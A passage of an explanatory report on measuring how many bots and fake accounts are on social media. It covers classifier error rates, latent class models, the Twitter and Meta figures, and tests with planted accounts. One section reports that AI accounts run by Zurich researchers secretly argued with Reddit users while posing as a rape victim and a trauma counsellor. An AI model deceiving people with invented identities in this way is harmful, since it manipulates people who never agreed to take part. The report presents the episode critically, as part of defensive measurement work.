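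Varol and colleagues adjusted for this when they measured accuracy, weighting agreement by how common each score was among the 14 million accounts. Their honeypot-trained classifier agreed with the annotators 86% of the time, so it disagreed on 14% of accounts, which is as large as the prevalence they were trying to measure. If the 86% figure and the 9% estimate used the same threshold, the share that annotators would have called bots could have been between 5% and 23%, depending on how the errors were divided between missed bots and wrongly flagged humans.

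The researchers warned that the estimate depended heavily on how one defined a bot. They also thought 15% might be too low, since well-disguised bots could have fooled the annotators. Their result is reasonable as a count of accounts that looked like the bots in their data, but it is weak evidence for the 15% prevalence that Botometer later assumed.

### Estimating prevalence from the scores

A threshold discards information, because an account just above it counts the same as one with the maximum score. Wu and Resnick compared two methods that use the full range of scores. Both use a base dataset, in which people have labelled a sample, to estimate prevalence in a target dataset without new labels.

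- The probabilistic estimator converts each target score into a probability with the base dataset's calibration curve, then averages the probabilities. It assumes that the curve is stable.
- The mixture model takes the base dataset's score distributions for positives and negatives, and looks for the mix of the two that best matches the target's scores. It assumes that those distributions are stable.

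They tested both on simulated datasets of 20,000 items, for which they knew the true prevalence. They held the score distributions fixed in half of the tests and the calibration curve fixed in the other half. They also varied how well the classifier separated positives from negatives.

| What stayed the same | Classifier | True prevalence | Mixture model | Probabilistic estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
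| Score distributions | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Score distributions | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Each method was accurate when its assumption held, even with a weak classifier. When the assumption was wrong, the estimates were further off with the weak classifier than with the strong one. In the last row, the mixture model estimated 98% prevalence for a population in which about a third of items were positive. Its confidence interval ran from 92% to 100%, so a reader could not tell from the interval that the assumption was wrong.

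The choice of method also mattered with real data. Wu and Resnick estimated how many comments on news stories were toxic in each week of 2022, and the two methods' estimates differed by much more than the sampling error. Late in the year, the methods gave opposite results for whether Twitter or Reddit had more toxic comments.

As a check, researchers can repeat the analysis with two independent classifiers and prefer the method under which the classifiers' estimates agree. They can also label some accounts from the target dataset to see which property stayed the same. Wu and Resnick advise against estimating prevalence with a classifier trained on other data unless people label at least a sample of the new data.

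### BotPercent

*BotPercent* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector built to estimate the share of bots in a Twitter community. The detector uses eight models trained on merged datasets with 1.2 million accounts. It calibrates each model with temperature scaling, a one-parameter method that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. It then takes a weighted combination of the models, classifies each account as bot or human, and reports the share classified as bots.

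BotPercent was tested on ten communities from TwiBot-22, each with 10,000 accounts, half of them labelled as bots. It overestimated the share of bots by 3.9% on average, compared with 23.8% without calibration. Its estimates also stayed close to the labels in further tests where the share of bots ranged from 10% to 90%.

Temperature scaling never moves a probability across 0.5, so it would not change the count from a single model with that threshold. It helps BotPercent by changing how much each model contributes to the combined score. The final estimate is still a count of flagged accounts, so its accuracy depends on false positives and false negatives cancelling out. Tan and colleagues found that BotPercent was only 73% accurate on individual accounts labelled by experts.

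Another of their experiments shows that a single account field can change the estimated share of bots. They altered only whether accounts in the ten communities were marked as verified by Twitter, and compared the estimates. The true share was always 50%.

| Detector | Every account marked verified | Every account marked unverified |
|---|---|---|
| BotRGCN | 0.01% | 84% |
| RGT | 0.04% | 83% |
| BotPercent | 48% | 60% |

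BotRGCN and RGT had learned to treat verification as near proof that an account was human. BotPercent relied on it much less, but its estimate still moved by 12 points. Since X now sells verification, a detector like the first two could give a lower estimate of bots because more bots had bought subscriptions.

Tan and colleagues then applied BotPercent to two polls that Elon Musk held on Twitter in late 2022, on whether to reinstate Donald Trump's account and whether Musk should step down as head of the company. They estimated that 8% to 14% of the accounts that liked, replied to or reposted the polls were bots, and suggested that bots could have changed the outcomes. This goes further than the evidence allows, because the list of voters was not public and they could not measure the share of bots among voters. They also had no labels for the accounts they counted, so they could not check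 whether the errors still cancelled out. A false positive rate of 8% would produce the lower estimate even if none of the accounts were bots.

### The dispute over Twitter's 5%

In May 2022, Musk put his agreed purchase of Twitter on hold, questioning the company's statement that fewer than 5% of its monetisable daily active users were false or spam accounts. He later tried to withdraw, and his team produced the Botometer-based figure of 33% during the legal battle that followed. The two figures are not directly comparable because they are shares of different populations and come from different definitions and methods.

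| | Twitter | Musk's team |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Monetisable daily active users | Visible accounts |
| What the estimate covers | False or spam accounts | False or spam accounts, with Botometer's bot score as the evidence |
| Method | Staff reviewed a sample of accounts | Software scored accounts from public data |
| Estimate | Fewer than 5% | 33% |

Monetisable daily active users are, roughly, the accounts that log in and use Twitter on a given day in a way that lets the company earn money from them. There were 237.8 million on an average day in the second quarter of 2022. Varol (2022), in *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?*, points out that this count excludes dormant accounts, which an operator could buy and reactivate. Outsiders who collect tweets see a different population, because they miss people who only read and can miss groups of fake accounts that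 follow each other but never post.

Both shares could be right at once. Suppose Twitter has 200 million monetisable users on a given day, of which 8 million, or 4%, are fake. That day, one in five of the genuine users (38.4 million) and 6 million of the fake ones post. Another 6 million fake accounts post through software that bypasses Twitter's own site and apps, so the company does not count them as monetisable users. An outsider would see 50.4 million accounts posting, of which 12 million, or about 24%, would be fake.

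The two sides were also measuring different kinds of account, because Botometer looks for signs of automation and Twitter did not consider every automated account spam.

The 33% is also uninformative because the prevalence it implies depends on the classifier's specificity. If 33% was the share of accounts above a threshold, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a prevalence of 37% with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, but only 6% with the same sensitivity and a specificity of 70%. The studies described earlier imply that Botometer's specificity has varied even more than that between populations, from about 97.5% to less than 50%.

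Twitter's method was better suited to its claim. Parag Agrawal, then chief executive, said in May 2022 that staff had reviewed thousands of randomly chosen monetisable users, using private data such as IP addresses and phone numbers. Manually reviewing a random sample of the right population avoids the need to correct for a classifier's errors, but reviewers make mistakes too. If they caught only half of the fake accounts and never mislabelled a real one, a measured 4% would mean a true 8%. Twitter acknowledged in its regulatory filing that the real number could be higher than its estimate.

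Musk's figure therefore did not refute Twitter's. Outsiders could not confirm Twitter's figure either, because they lacked both the private data and the reviewers' individual decisions. *How many bots are on Twitter?* (Nieman Lab, 2022), by Botometer's creators, argued that the question was hard to answer and missed the point, since many accounts mix the characteristics of bots and people.

### Platforms' figures for fake accounts

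Meta still publishes an estimate for Facebook. In a report under the European Union's disinformation code, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's worldwide daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. Meta's definition of a fake account is broader than bots or influence operations and includes personal profiles created for a business or a pet, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*.

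The denominator is also easy to confuse. Social Media Today reported the 4% as a share of Facebook's more than three billion monthly users, a larger group than its daily users.

Meta also reports how many fake accounts it acts against, and these numbers are far larger. It acted against 692 million in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. In evidence to the UK Parliament, Meta (2026) gave a recent quarterly range of 687 million (second quarter of 2025) to 1.4 billion (fourth quarter of 2024). PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* describes an industry analysis that treats such totals as a proxy for the scale of fraud and other harm.

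These totals measure enforcement over a period, whereas prevalence is the share of fake accounts among users at a given time. If Meta removes an account within minutes, and then removes ten more that its owner opens, the total can rise by 11 while hardly any fake accounts remain active. The total could fall because there were fewer fake accounts or because Meta found fewer of them. It excludes the millions of sign-up attempts that Meta blocks each day, so it would also fall if Meta blocked more of them.

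Meta told Parliament that its systems had found 99.9% of the 1.1 billion accounts before any user reported them. This figure is a share of the accounts Meta acted on, so it excludes the fake accounts Meta missed and isn't a measure of sensitivity. If Meta had missed half of all fake accounts, the figure could still be 99.9%.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of 2026 put the precision of the company's enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These are averages over its enforcement in general, so they may not hold for fake accounts. Even if the precision for fake accounts were known, the number of removals would not be enough to calculate how many fake accounts there were. The true number equals the number of flags multiplied by precision and divided by sensitivity, and the sensitivity is missing.

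Meta estimates prevalence by reviewing samples, which avoids that problem but makes the estimates sensitive to how reviewers work. The Irish Times' *Does Facebook really know how many fake accounts it has?* reports that Facebook cut its estimate of fake accounts sharply in 2016, more than quadrupled it a year later, and then raised it by 36% to 116 million. In *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?*, Schultz (2019), then Facebook's head of analytics, maintained that the company measured them correctly within the method's limitations. The large revisions do not disprove this, but they make it hard to tell a change in the number of fake accounts from a change in measurement.

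Meta attributed a recent rise in the measured prevalence of bullying and harassment largely to better training for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta announced that it is using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content, and that its next reports will reflect this. If it does the same for fake accounts, the published share could jump or fall because of the new method alone. Publishing estimates from both methods for the same quarter would let readers separate the effect of the new method from a real change in prevalence.

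## Estimating error rates from detectors that disagree

Twitter's staff could review a sample of accounts using private data. Outside researchers can't, but they can run several detectors on the same accounts. Even if none of the detectors is reliable enough to check the others against, the pattern of agreement and disagreement limits how accurate they can be.

### What disagreement proves

If two detectors give opposite answers about an account, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a share d of accounts, their error rates must therefore add up to at least d. The exact relation is:

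e₁ + e₂ = d + 2b

Here e₁ and e₂ are the shares of accounts that each detector gets wrong, and b is the share that both get wrong. The only requirement is that each account has one true status.

Geissler, Bär and colleagues used Botometer to find bots among accounts that posted pro-Russian hashtags (*Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine*, 2022). They checked the results by running Bot Sentinel on the 2,661 accounts with enough tweets. The two tools agreed on 61.93% of these accounts. One of them must be wrong about each of the others, so their error rates add up to at least 38%. Geissler and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95% for Bot Sentinel. If it was that accurate here, Botometer was wrong about at least 33% of the accounts.

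Geissler and colleagues nevertheless considered the check a success, because Botometer flagged 25.29% of the accounts and Bot Sentinel 26.53%. But the tools mostly flagged different accounts. The published figures imply that only 6.9% of accounts were flagged by both, close to the 6.7% expected if each tool had flagged accounts at random at its own rate. A flag from one tool therefore barely helped predict whether the other would flag the same account.

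They attribute the disagreement to definitions, since Bot Sentinel looks for inappropriate accounts in general. According to Varol, its targets include bots and people who pretend to be something they are not. Different definitions may well explain the disagreement, but tools with different targets can't validate each other. The bound still applies once a researcher chooses a target, because a tool with a different target will misclassify some accounts.

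The direction of the disagreements gives a second limit on the detectors' accuracy. Of all the accounts, 19.7% were flagged by Bot Sentinel but not by Botometer, and each of these is either a bot that Botometer missed or a human that Bot Sentinel wrongly flagged. If Botometer's sensitivity and Bot Sentinel's specificity were both at least x, such accounts could make up at most 1 − x of the total. The two figures therefore can't both have been above about 80%.

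*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) generalises this reasoning by working through every possible set of true answers and discarding the scores that contradict the observed counts. Any disagreement rules out some scores, but two detectors that always agree could both be right every time or wrong every time, so complete agreement rules out none.

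### What labelling the disagreements settles

Researchers who can label only a few accounts could start with those on which two detectors disagree. These labels are enough to show which detector is more accurate, because both make the same number of mistakes on the accounts where they agree. The labels are not always enough to show which detector has the higher F1, as Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*.

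In one example, two detectors disagree on three of ten items. Detector A flags all three and detector B flags none, and only one of the three is positive. Four of the ten items are positive, so the other three positives are among the seven items on which the detectors agree. Suppose both detectors flag three of those seven.

| True status of the three items that both flag | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|
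| All positive | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| None positive | 0.20 | 0 |

B is more accurate in both cases, but A has the higher F1 in the second. Labelling only the accounts on which the detectors disagree also can't measure b, the share of accounts that both get wrong. Measuring b requires labels for some of the accounts on which they agree.

### Three detectors and one election

Schuchard and Crooks (2021), in *Insights into elections*, compared three detectors on 3.2 million accounts that tweeted about the 2018 US midterm elections. They used two account classifiers, Botometer and Bot-hunter, and counted scores of 0.8 or more as flags. The third detector, DeBot, looks for accounts that act in synchrony, and they searched its archive of past results.

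Botometer flagged 121,780 accounts, Bot-hunter 130,553 and DeBot 20,605. The table shows how many accounts each pair of detectors both flagged, including the eight that all three flagged. The last column shows the overlap expected if the detectors flagged accounts independently.

| Pair | Accounts both flagged | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Botometer and Bot-hunter | 16,573 | 4,965 |
| Bot-hunter and DeBot | 1,485 | 840 |
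| Botometer and DeBot | 396 | 784 |

Botometer or Bot-hunter flagged 254,492 accounts, and 93% of these had a flag from only one of them. The two detectors disagreed on 6.8% of all accounts, so their error rates add up to at least 6.8%. That figure looks low only because both left most accounts unflagged. If Botometer's flags were exactly right, Bot-hunter's precision would be 13% and its sensitivity 14%. If every flag from either detector was right, each would have missed at least 45% of the bots.

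Schuchard and Crooks conclude from the small overlap that the detectors find different kinds of bots, and they recommend combining several. That is plausible, since DeBot was built to look for something different. But the overlap would also be small if most flags were false and each detector made its own mistakes, and combining them would then mainly add false positives. Missing scores also reduced the overlap, because Botometer could not score accounts that Twitter had already suspended, and DeBot's archive covered a limited number of accounts.

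*Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* reports that the bot detectors Botometer and Tweetbotornot mostly found the same bots in labelled datasets, although an earlier study had found very little overlap between them in political data. One possible reason is that labelled datasets contain many bots that are easy to recognise.

### Counting equations and unknowns

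The bounds do not show which detector is making the mistakes. Latent class models try to estimate each detector's error rates by treating the true status as a hidden ("latent") class. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents one for medical records, where observers can make mistakes and nobody knows the patient's true answer. The algorithm starts with a guess about each case, such as the majority's answer. It calculates every observer's error rates as if the guesses were right, uses those rates to improve the guesses, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

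Whether the data can determine the error rates depends partly on how many equations there are. Two detectors sort accounts into four groups: flagged by both, only by the first, only by the second, or by neither. The four shares add up to 1, so only three are independent. If the detectors' mistakes are also independent, the share that both flag is:

πs₁s₂ + (1 − π)(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)

As before, π is the prevalence, s is a detector's sensitivity and c is its specificity. The other groups have similar formulas.

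| Data | Equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two detectors, one population | 3 | 5 (two sensitivities, two specificities, one prevalence) |
| Two detectors, two populations | 6 | 6 (the same error rates, two prevalences) |
| Three detectors, one population | 7 | 7 (three sensitivities, three specificities, one prevalence) |
| Four detectors, one population | 15 | 9 (four sensitivities, four specificities, one prevalence) |

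The second row is the method that Hui and Walter (1980) introduced in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*. With only two detectors and one population, analysts have to make assumptions about some of the unknown values. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (Evans, 2022) applies the medical methods to machine learning and recommends using two detectors on one population only when analysts already know enough about the classifiers or the prevalence. Researchers studying bots usually want to estimate the prevalence too.

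Having enough equations does not guarantee a single solution. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 16.25% of a population with 15% bots. So does a detector with a sensitivity of 0.05 and a specificity of 0.20 if 85% of the population are bots. Swapping the bot and human labels in any solution produces another solution. Analysts rule out the swapped solution by assuming that the detectors are better than guessing.

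### Three assumptions

The Hui–Walter method assumes that detectors make independent mistakes given an account's true status, that each detector has the same error rates in both populations, and that prevalence differs between the two.

Independence means that among human accounts, and separately among bots, a flag from one detector does not make a flag from another more likely. Bot detectors probably don't meet this condition, because many learn from the same public datasets and use the same features, such as account age or posting frequency. The annotators who label their training data also have similar ideas about how bots behave, and may share partisan biases.

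The midterm data contradict the assumption that the detectors make independent mistakes. Under that assumption, if all three detectors are better than guessing, every pair must overlap more often than unrelated flags would. If one is worse than guessing, it overlaps less than expected with both of the others. Zero or two pairs can therefore fall below expectation, but not one. In the midterm data only one pair does, Botometer and DeBot, and the shortfall is much too large to be sampling error, so no error rates and prevalence can satisfy the equations. Suspended accounts that Botometer could not score may explain part of this, but a latent class analysis of the published flags would still fail.

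Error rates are also unlikely to be equal across populations, since Botometer's specificity seems to have varied widely between them. If the rates differ, a second population adds three equations and five unknowns, for a total of six equations and ten unknowns.

The two populations must have different shares of bots, because otherwise the second would only repeat the first one's equations. This is easier to arrange, for example by comparing accounts that had tweeted a suspicious hashtag with a random sample of users. But populations with very different shares of bots probably differ in other ways too, such as how active their humans are, which makes equal error rates less likely.

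*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tested the method on data with known answers. The task was to predict which adults earn more than $50,000 a year, and the two populations were 10,771 women and 21,790 men. The method estimated the share of high earners well in both groups, but the 95% intervals for the two classifiers' error rates all missed the true values, which was detectable only because the answers were known.

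### How shared mistakes pass for accuracy

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 accounts are bots, and three detectors all respond to heavy posting. Of the 2,000 heavy posters, 400 are bots and 1,600 are humans. Each detector flags 90% of the heavy posters and 5% of the other accounts, and within each of these two groups the detectors make mistakes independently of each other.

A latent class model divides accounts into two groups that explain why the detectors agree. It separates the heavy posters from everybody else and classifies the heavy posters as bots.

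| | Latent class estimate | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 10% |
| Sensitivity of each detector | 90% | 39% |
| Specificity of each detector | 95% | 80% |
| Precision of each detector | 82% | 18% |

The detectors' mistakes are far from independent. Each detector flags 20% of human accounts, but 73% of those that another detector has flagged. The estimates still fit the observed flags perfectly, so no test of fit could show that they are wrong. Adding ten more detectors of the same kind would make the estimates more precise but no more correct.

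Language models used as annotators also share mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models used as judges. A standard formula converts k judges with an average correlation of ρ into k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, which here is about 3.5. Errors were even more correlated among the most accurate models, including those from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models were worth only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. A unanimous panel is therefore much weaker evidence about an account than nine independent judgments would be.

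### Why checks of fit often blame the wrong detector

With three detectors in one population, estimating the seven unknowns takes all seven equations. A fourth detector leaves six spare equations, which analysts can use to check whether the model fits.

Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, studied how well checks of this assumption work. They simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients, and fitted a model that assumed the tests' errors were independent. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of sample size, prevalence and error rates.

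The model overestimated the sensitivity of the two related tests by a median of 9 percentage points, and sometimes by almost 40. Its 95% intervals for these sensitivities contained the true value only about 18% of the time, and about 5% of the time with 5,000 patients. A larger sample narrowed the intervals but did not remove the bias.

The most common check, a plot of the correlations that the model leaves unexplained, showed that something was wrong in 74% of datasets. But it identified the related pair only 12% of the time and flagged the two unrelated tests instead 65% of the time. The model usually accounted for the strongest agreement by assigning the related tests higher accuracy, so it underpredicted how often the other two agreed. The check worked best when the unrelated tests were much more accurate than the related ones. A researcher who relied on this check for bot detectors could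 discard the wrong pair.

### Allowing for shared mistakes

The model can include dependence between detectors, but each dependent pair adds two unknowns, one for bots and one for humans. With three detectors in one population, allowing for dependence in all three pairs raises the number of unknowns from 7 to 13, while the number of equations stays at 7. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, describe this as too little information for a unique estimate.

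Analysts can add more detectors or outside information, for example by assuming that only certain pairs of detectors are related. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that this kind of assumption suits language models poorly, because shared training data and prompts create links between models throughout a panel. The same could be true of bot detectors that share datasets and features.

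*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that wrongly assuming independence was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth, but this depends on how far the tests are from independent. In the heavy-posting example, treating one detector as the truth would give the others a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 93%. Both are too high, but they are closer to the true values than the latent class estimates.

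### Accepting a range

Another response is to give up on a single estimate. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) that if nothing limits how the errors are related, several classifiers' answers are compatible with any prevalence of bots from 0% to 100%, because bots and humans might produce the same pattern of flags. This holds even if we assume bots get at least as many flags as humans, since they could get equally many.

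Knowing a minimum for a detector's sensitivity (s) and specificity (c) is enough to narrow the range. If the detector flags a share q of accounts, the prevalence lies between these limits:

(q + c − 1) / c ≤ π ≤ q / s

The lower limit assumes that the detector misses no bots, and the upper limit assumes that it flags no humans. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, the formula does not need exact error rates. It also holds for several detectors, however many mistakes they share, so the prevalence must lie within all of their ranges.

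In the heavy-posting example, each detector flags 22% of accounts. If a trusted sample showed that sensitivity was at least 38% and specificity at least 79%, the prevalence would be between 1% and 58%. That range is too wide to be much use, but it includes the true prevalence of 10%, whereas the latent class estimate of 20% is precise but wrong. Adding a detector that flags 9% of accounts and has a sensitivity of at least 70% and a specificity of at least 98% would narrow the range to between 7% and 13%.

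Chen and colleagues also recommend recording which classifier gave each answer instead of just counting votes. Doing this with three language models that labelled toxic content roughly halved the width of the range. The method reduces how much researchers must know about the detectors, but they still need to get the minimum error rates from data labelled correctly for the accounts under study. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes.

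### Using unrelated evidence

Shared mistakes are less likely if the detectors rely on different evidence. The veterinary study *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* allowed for dependence between two blood tests that measured the same biological process, but treated both as independent of two tests of another kind. For influence operations, one detector might use the content of posts, another the hours at which accounts are active, and a third the payment records of a firm that hires commenters. A fan who repeats an operation's slogans might fool the first detector but should not appear in the payment records.

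Detectors that use unrelated evidence are less likely to share false positives, but they can still miss the same accounts. Okkaoglu and colleagues note that the sensitivity of every medical test may depend on how severe a disease is. Similarly, the sensitivity of every detector may depend on how careful an operation is, since one that varies its wording may also vary its posting hours and hide its payments.

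Suppose an operation has 1,000 accounts, half of them careless and half careful. A timing detector and payment records each identify 80% of the careless accounts and 10% of the careful ones, independently within each half, and neither flags any account outside the operation. Each identifies 450 accounts, and 325 appear on both lists. An analyst who assumes the two methods are independent across the whole operation would estimate the timing detector's sensitivity at 325 / 450, or 72%, and the size of the operation at 450 / 0.722, or about 623 accounts. The true sensitivity is 45%, and the analyst would not know that the estimate leaves out 377 accounts.

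There seems to be no published latent class analysis of detectors for bots or influence operations. Outside researchers could already combine detectors based on content and timing, but the payment records needed for a third detector usually belong to the vendors, the people who hire them, or the platforms that sell advertising. Those records would also show who paid for some of the accounts, so researchers could use them as reference labels for the other two detectors without a latent class model.

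## Tests with planted accounts and simulated campaigns

Evaluators can write bots or buy fake followers from a vendor, then check whether a detector finds them. Because they already know these accounts are fake, the labels do not depend on annotators, a platform's judgement or other detectors.

Planted accounts are enough to measure a classifier's sensitivity, but measuring its specificity requires accounts that the evaluator knows are ordinary, which most designs do not include.

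| Design | Ordinary accounts | What the evaluator can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Buy fake engagement on a live platform | The platform's users, whom the evaluator does not check | Sensitivity |
| Run harmless bots on a live platform | The platform's users, whom the evaluator does not check | Sensitivity |
| Run bots on a closed platform with volunteers | The volunteers | Both error rates |
| Add an invented campaign to real data | Real accounts of unknown status | Sensitivity, and an approximate false positive rate |
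| Simulate a whole platform | Simulated accounts | Both error rates, but only for the simulation |

### Buying fake engagement

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has bought fake engagement in six rounds since 2019 to see how much of it platforms remove. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, in autumn 2025, when the team published 126 non-political posts on seven platforms and ordered likes, comments, shares, views and followers from ten vendors. They identified 30,011 accounts that had delivered the engagement and checked five weeks later which still existed. They also tracked how much of the engagement remained after four weeks.

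| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement removed |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 30% |
| X | 82% | 57% |
| YouTube | 55% | 44% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 0% |
| Facebook | 39% | 21% |
| Instagram | 22% | 16% |
| TikTok | 4% | 17% or 32% (the report gives both) |

On average, platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. This average weights the seven rates in the table equally, however many accounts the team found on each platform, so it is not the share of the 30,011 accounts that disappeared.

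The two columns can differ widely. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted nearly all of the accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place, so its sensitivity is 96% for fake accounts but only 30% for fake likes and comments. The second figure is the relevant one for judging whether a post's popularity is real.

Removal is also an imperfect measure of detection. A platform may recognise an account as inauthentic and choose not to remove it, or remove it for something it did for another customer. The table also doesn't measure false positives, because the team did not check how many genuine accounts the platforms deleted. VKontakte's 96% could therefore come from a precise detector or from one that also flags many genuine accounts.

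The team then reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms. Five days later, no platform had removed more than a quarter of them, and VKontakte had removed only 2%. VKontakte's figure is consistent with its earlier one, because the team could report only accounts that were still online, and these were the few that VKontakte had already missed. TikTok removed the fake activity from a sample of posts that the researchers showed it, but not from the other posts. Once an evaluator has told a platform which accounts or posts to check, the test measures how the platform responds to reports, not how well it detects fake activity.

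### Running harmless bots

Purchases test only what vendors sell, so some researchers build their own bots. Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Bot Policies*, ran a bot on each of eight platforms in June and July 2024. The bot published AI-generated posts, nearly all containing only the word "test", and had no contact with other users. The researchers consulted their university's ethics review board beforehand.

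The researchers concluded that all eight platforms had failed to detect the bot. But Facebook and Instagram each suspended three accounts before a fourth survived, so each caught three of four accounts. The researchers suspected that their own testing routine had triggered these suspensions. On Reddit, the bot posted in a private forum that the researchers had created and broke no rule, so Reddit had no violation to detect.

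One surviving account is very weak evidence about sensitivity, because a platform that catches half of these bots will miss a single bot half the time. Researchers would need 29 accounts, all of which survived, to show with 95% confidence that a platform catches fewer than 10% of such bots. They would also need posts containing more than the word "test", which doesn't distinguish a machine's writing from a person's, or an influence operation from an idle user.

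### Ethical limits

Both projects deliberately kept their tests mild, unlike researchers at the University of Zurich, who secretly ran AI accounts that argued with users of the Reddit forum r/changemyview in a study of persuasion. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes accounts that posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. The researchers maintained that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules.

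According to a copy of the moderators' announcement in the AI Incident Database, they learned of the experiment only afterwards, from a message saying that a university review board had approved it. The university's ethics committee had in fact advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers decided not to publish their results.

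The episode produced an accidental estimate of sensitivity. Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts that the researchers disclosed, or 62%, according to *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, an article in the University of Melbourne's magazine, Pursuit. But it is unclear whether the removals came before the disclosure, and any that resulted from it are not evidence of detection.

Buying engagement deceives fewer people, but it funds the vendors. The NATO centre's ten cryptocurrency payments totalled about $230. One provider, which the report describes as Russia-based, received an estimated $265,261 from all its customers over two years.

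Real influence operations discuss politics and deceive strangers, but responsible live tests do neither, for ethical reasons. Their accuracy figures therefore reflect a classifier's sensitivity to accounts that are milder than the ones that matter most.

### A closed platform with volunteers

Researchers can allow political persuasion if everyone exposed to it has agreed to take part. In the five-day experiment that La Gatta and colleagues analysed, 80 bots promoted positions on four issues, including a wealth tax and the safety of genetically modified food. The platform existed only for research, so the researchers knew for certain which accounts were bots.

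La Gatta and colleagues ran two existing detectors, BotBuster and RFS, each trained in turn on three older Twitter datasets. The precision, sensitivity and accuracy they report are consistent with a test set of 80 bots and 76 humans, so specificity can also be calculated.

| Detector | Training data | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotBuster | TwiBot-20 | 60% | 51% |
| BotBuster | Cresci-2017 | 43% | 62% |
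| BotBuster | Caverlee-2011 | 39% | 47% |
| RFS | TwiBot-20 | 65% | 29% |
| RFS | Cresci-2017 | 40% | 37% |
| RFS | Caverlee-2011 | 100% | 0% |

A detector that guesses has sensitivity and specificity that add up to 100%. Only two of the six detectors did better, and the best, at 111%, was within the margin of error of 100% for a test of 156 accounts. One detector flagged every account as a bot, yet its F1 of 0.68 beat the other detectors and the human participants, because about half of the test accounts were bots.

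The RFS results are less surprising than they look, because the bots had learned to avoid suspension by a detector of the same design. The specificity figures also come from an unusual group, paid online workers of whom 71% were aged 25 to 34 and 97% had a university degree. Most participants were not active. Specificity might be quite different for retired people who mostly share news articles, for example.

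### Adding a campaign to real data

A third approach avoids both deception and artificial users by adding planted accounts to a record of real activity. Jahn and Rendsvig did this on a small scale with the likes they bought for their study of Danish politics. Their method put the vendors' accounts in groups of their own.

Twitter released only the 100 most recent likers of a tweet at a time, so the researchers' software missed some of the bought likes that arrived in larger batches. The researchers knew these accounts were missing only because they had bought the likes. A detector's sensitivity on the collected accounts would therefore overstate the share of the vendors' accounts it could find in practice.

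The status of the other accounts remained unknown. The method placed 13,018 of the 47,714 users in groups of at least 50 with identical likes. The largest group had 3,217 accounts, all of which had liked the same tweet and no others in the data. Jahn and Rendsvig consider the large groups suspicious and argue that so many identical records are unlikely to arise by chance. However, most of these users had liked only one or two tweets. If a tweet becomes popular outside the usual audience for Danish politics, thousands of people may like it and nothing else in the data, and the method will group them even if they did not coordinate.

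In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) planted entire campaigns. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels between March and August 2025, a period that included the war between Israel and Iran. A language model then wrote posts for invented channels, usually ten per campaign. Each post imitated the style of a real channel, commented on the day's news and promoted a fictional story, such as a rumour about a new humanitarian corridor. The researchers added the posts to their copy of the data and published nothing on Telegram.

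One study created 20 types of simulated campaign, generated each one three times, and tested five coordination detectors on them. Three of the detectors look for surface overlap. Each of those three worked very well when a campaign contained the kind of overlap it measures, and was close to guessing otherwise.

| What the detector looks for | AUC when the campaign had this overlap | AUC when it did not |
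|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | 1.00 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Posts at the same moment | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |

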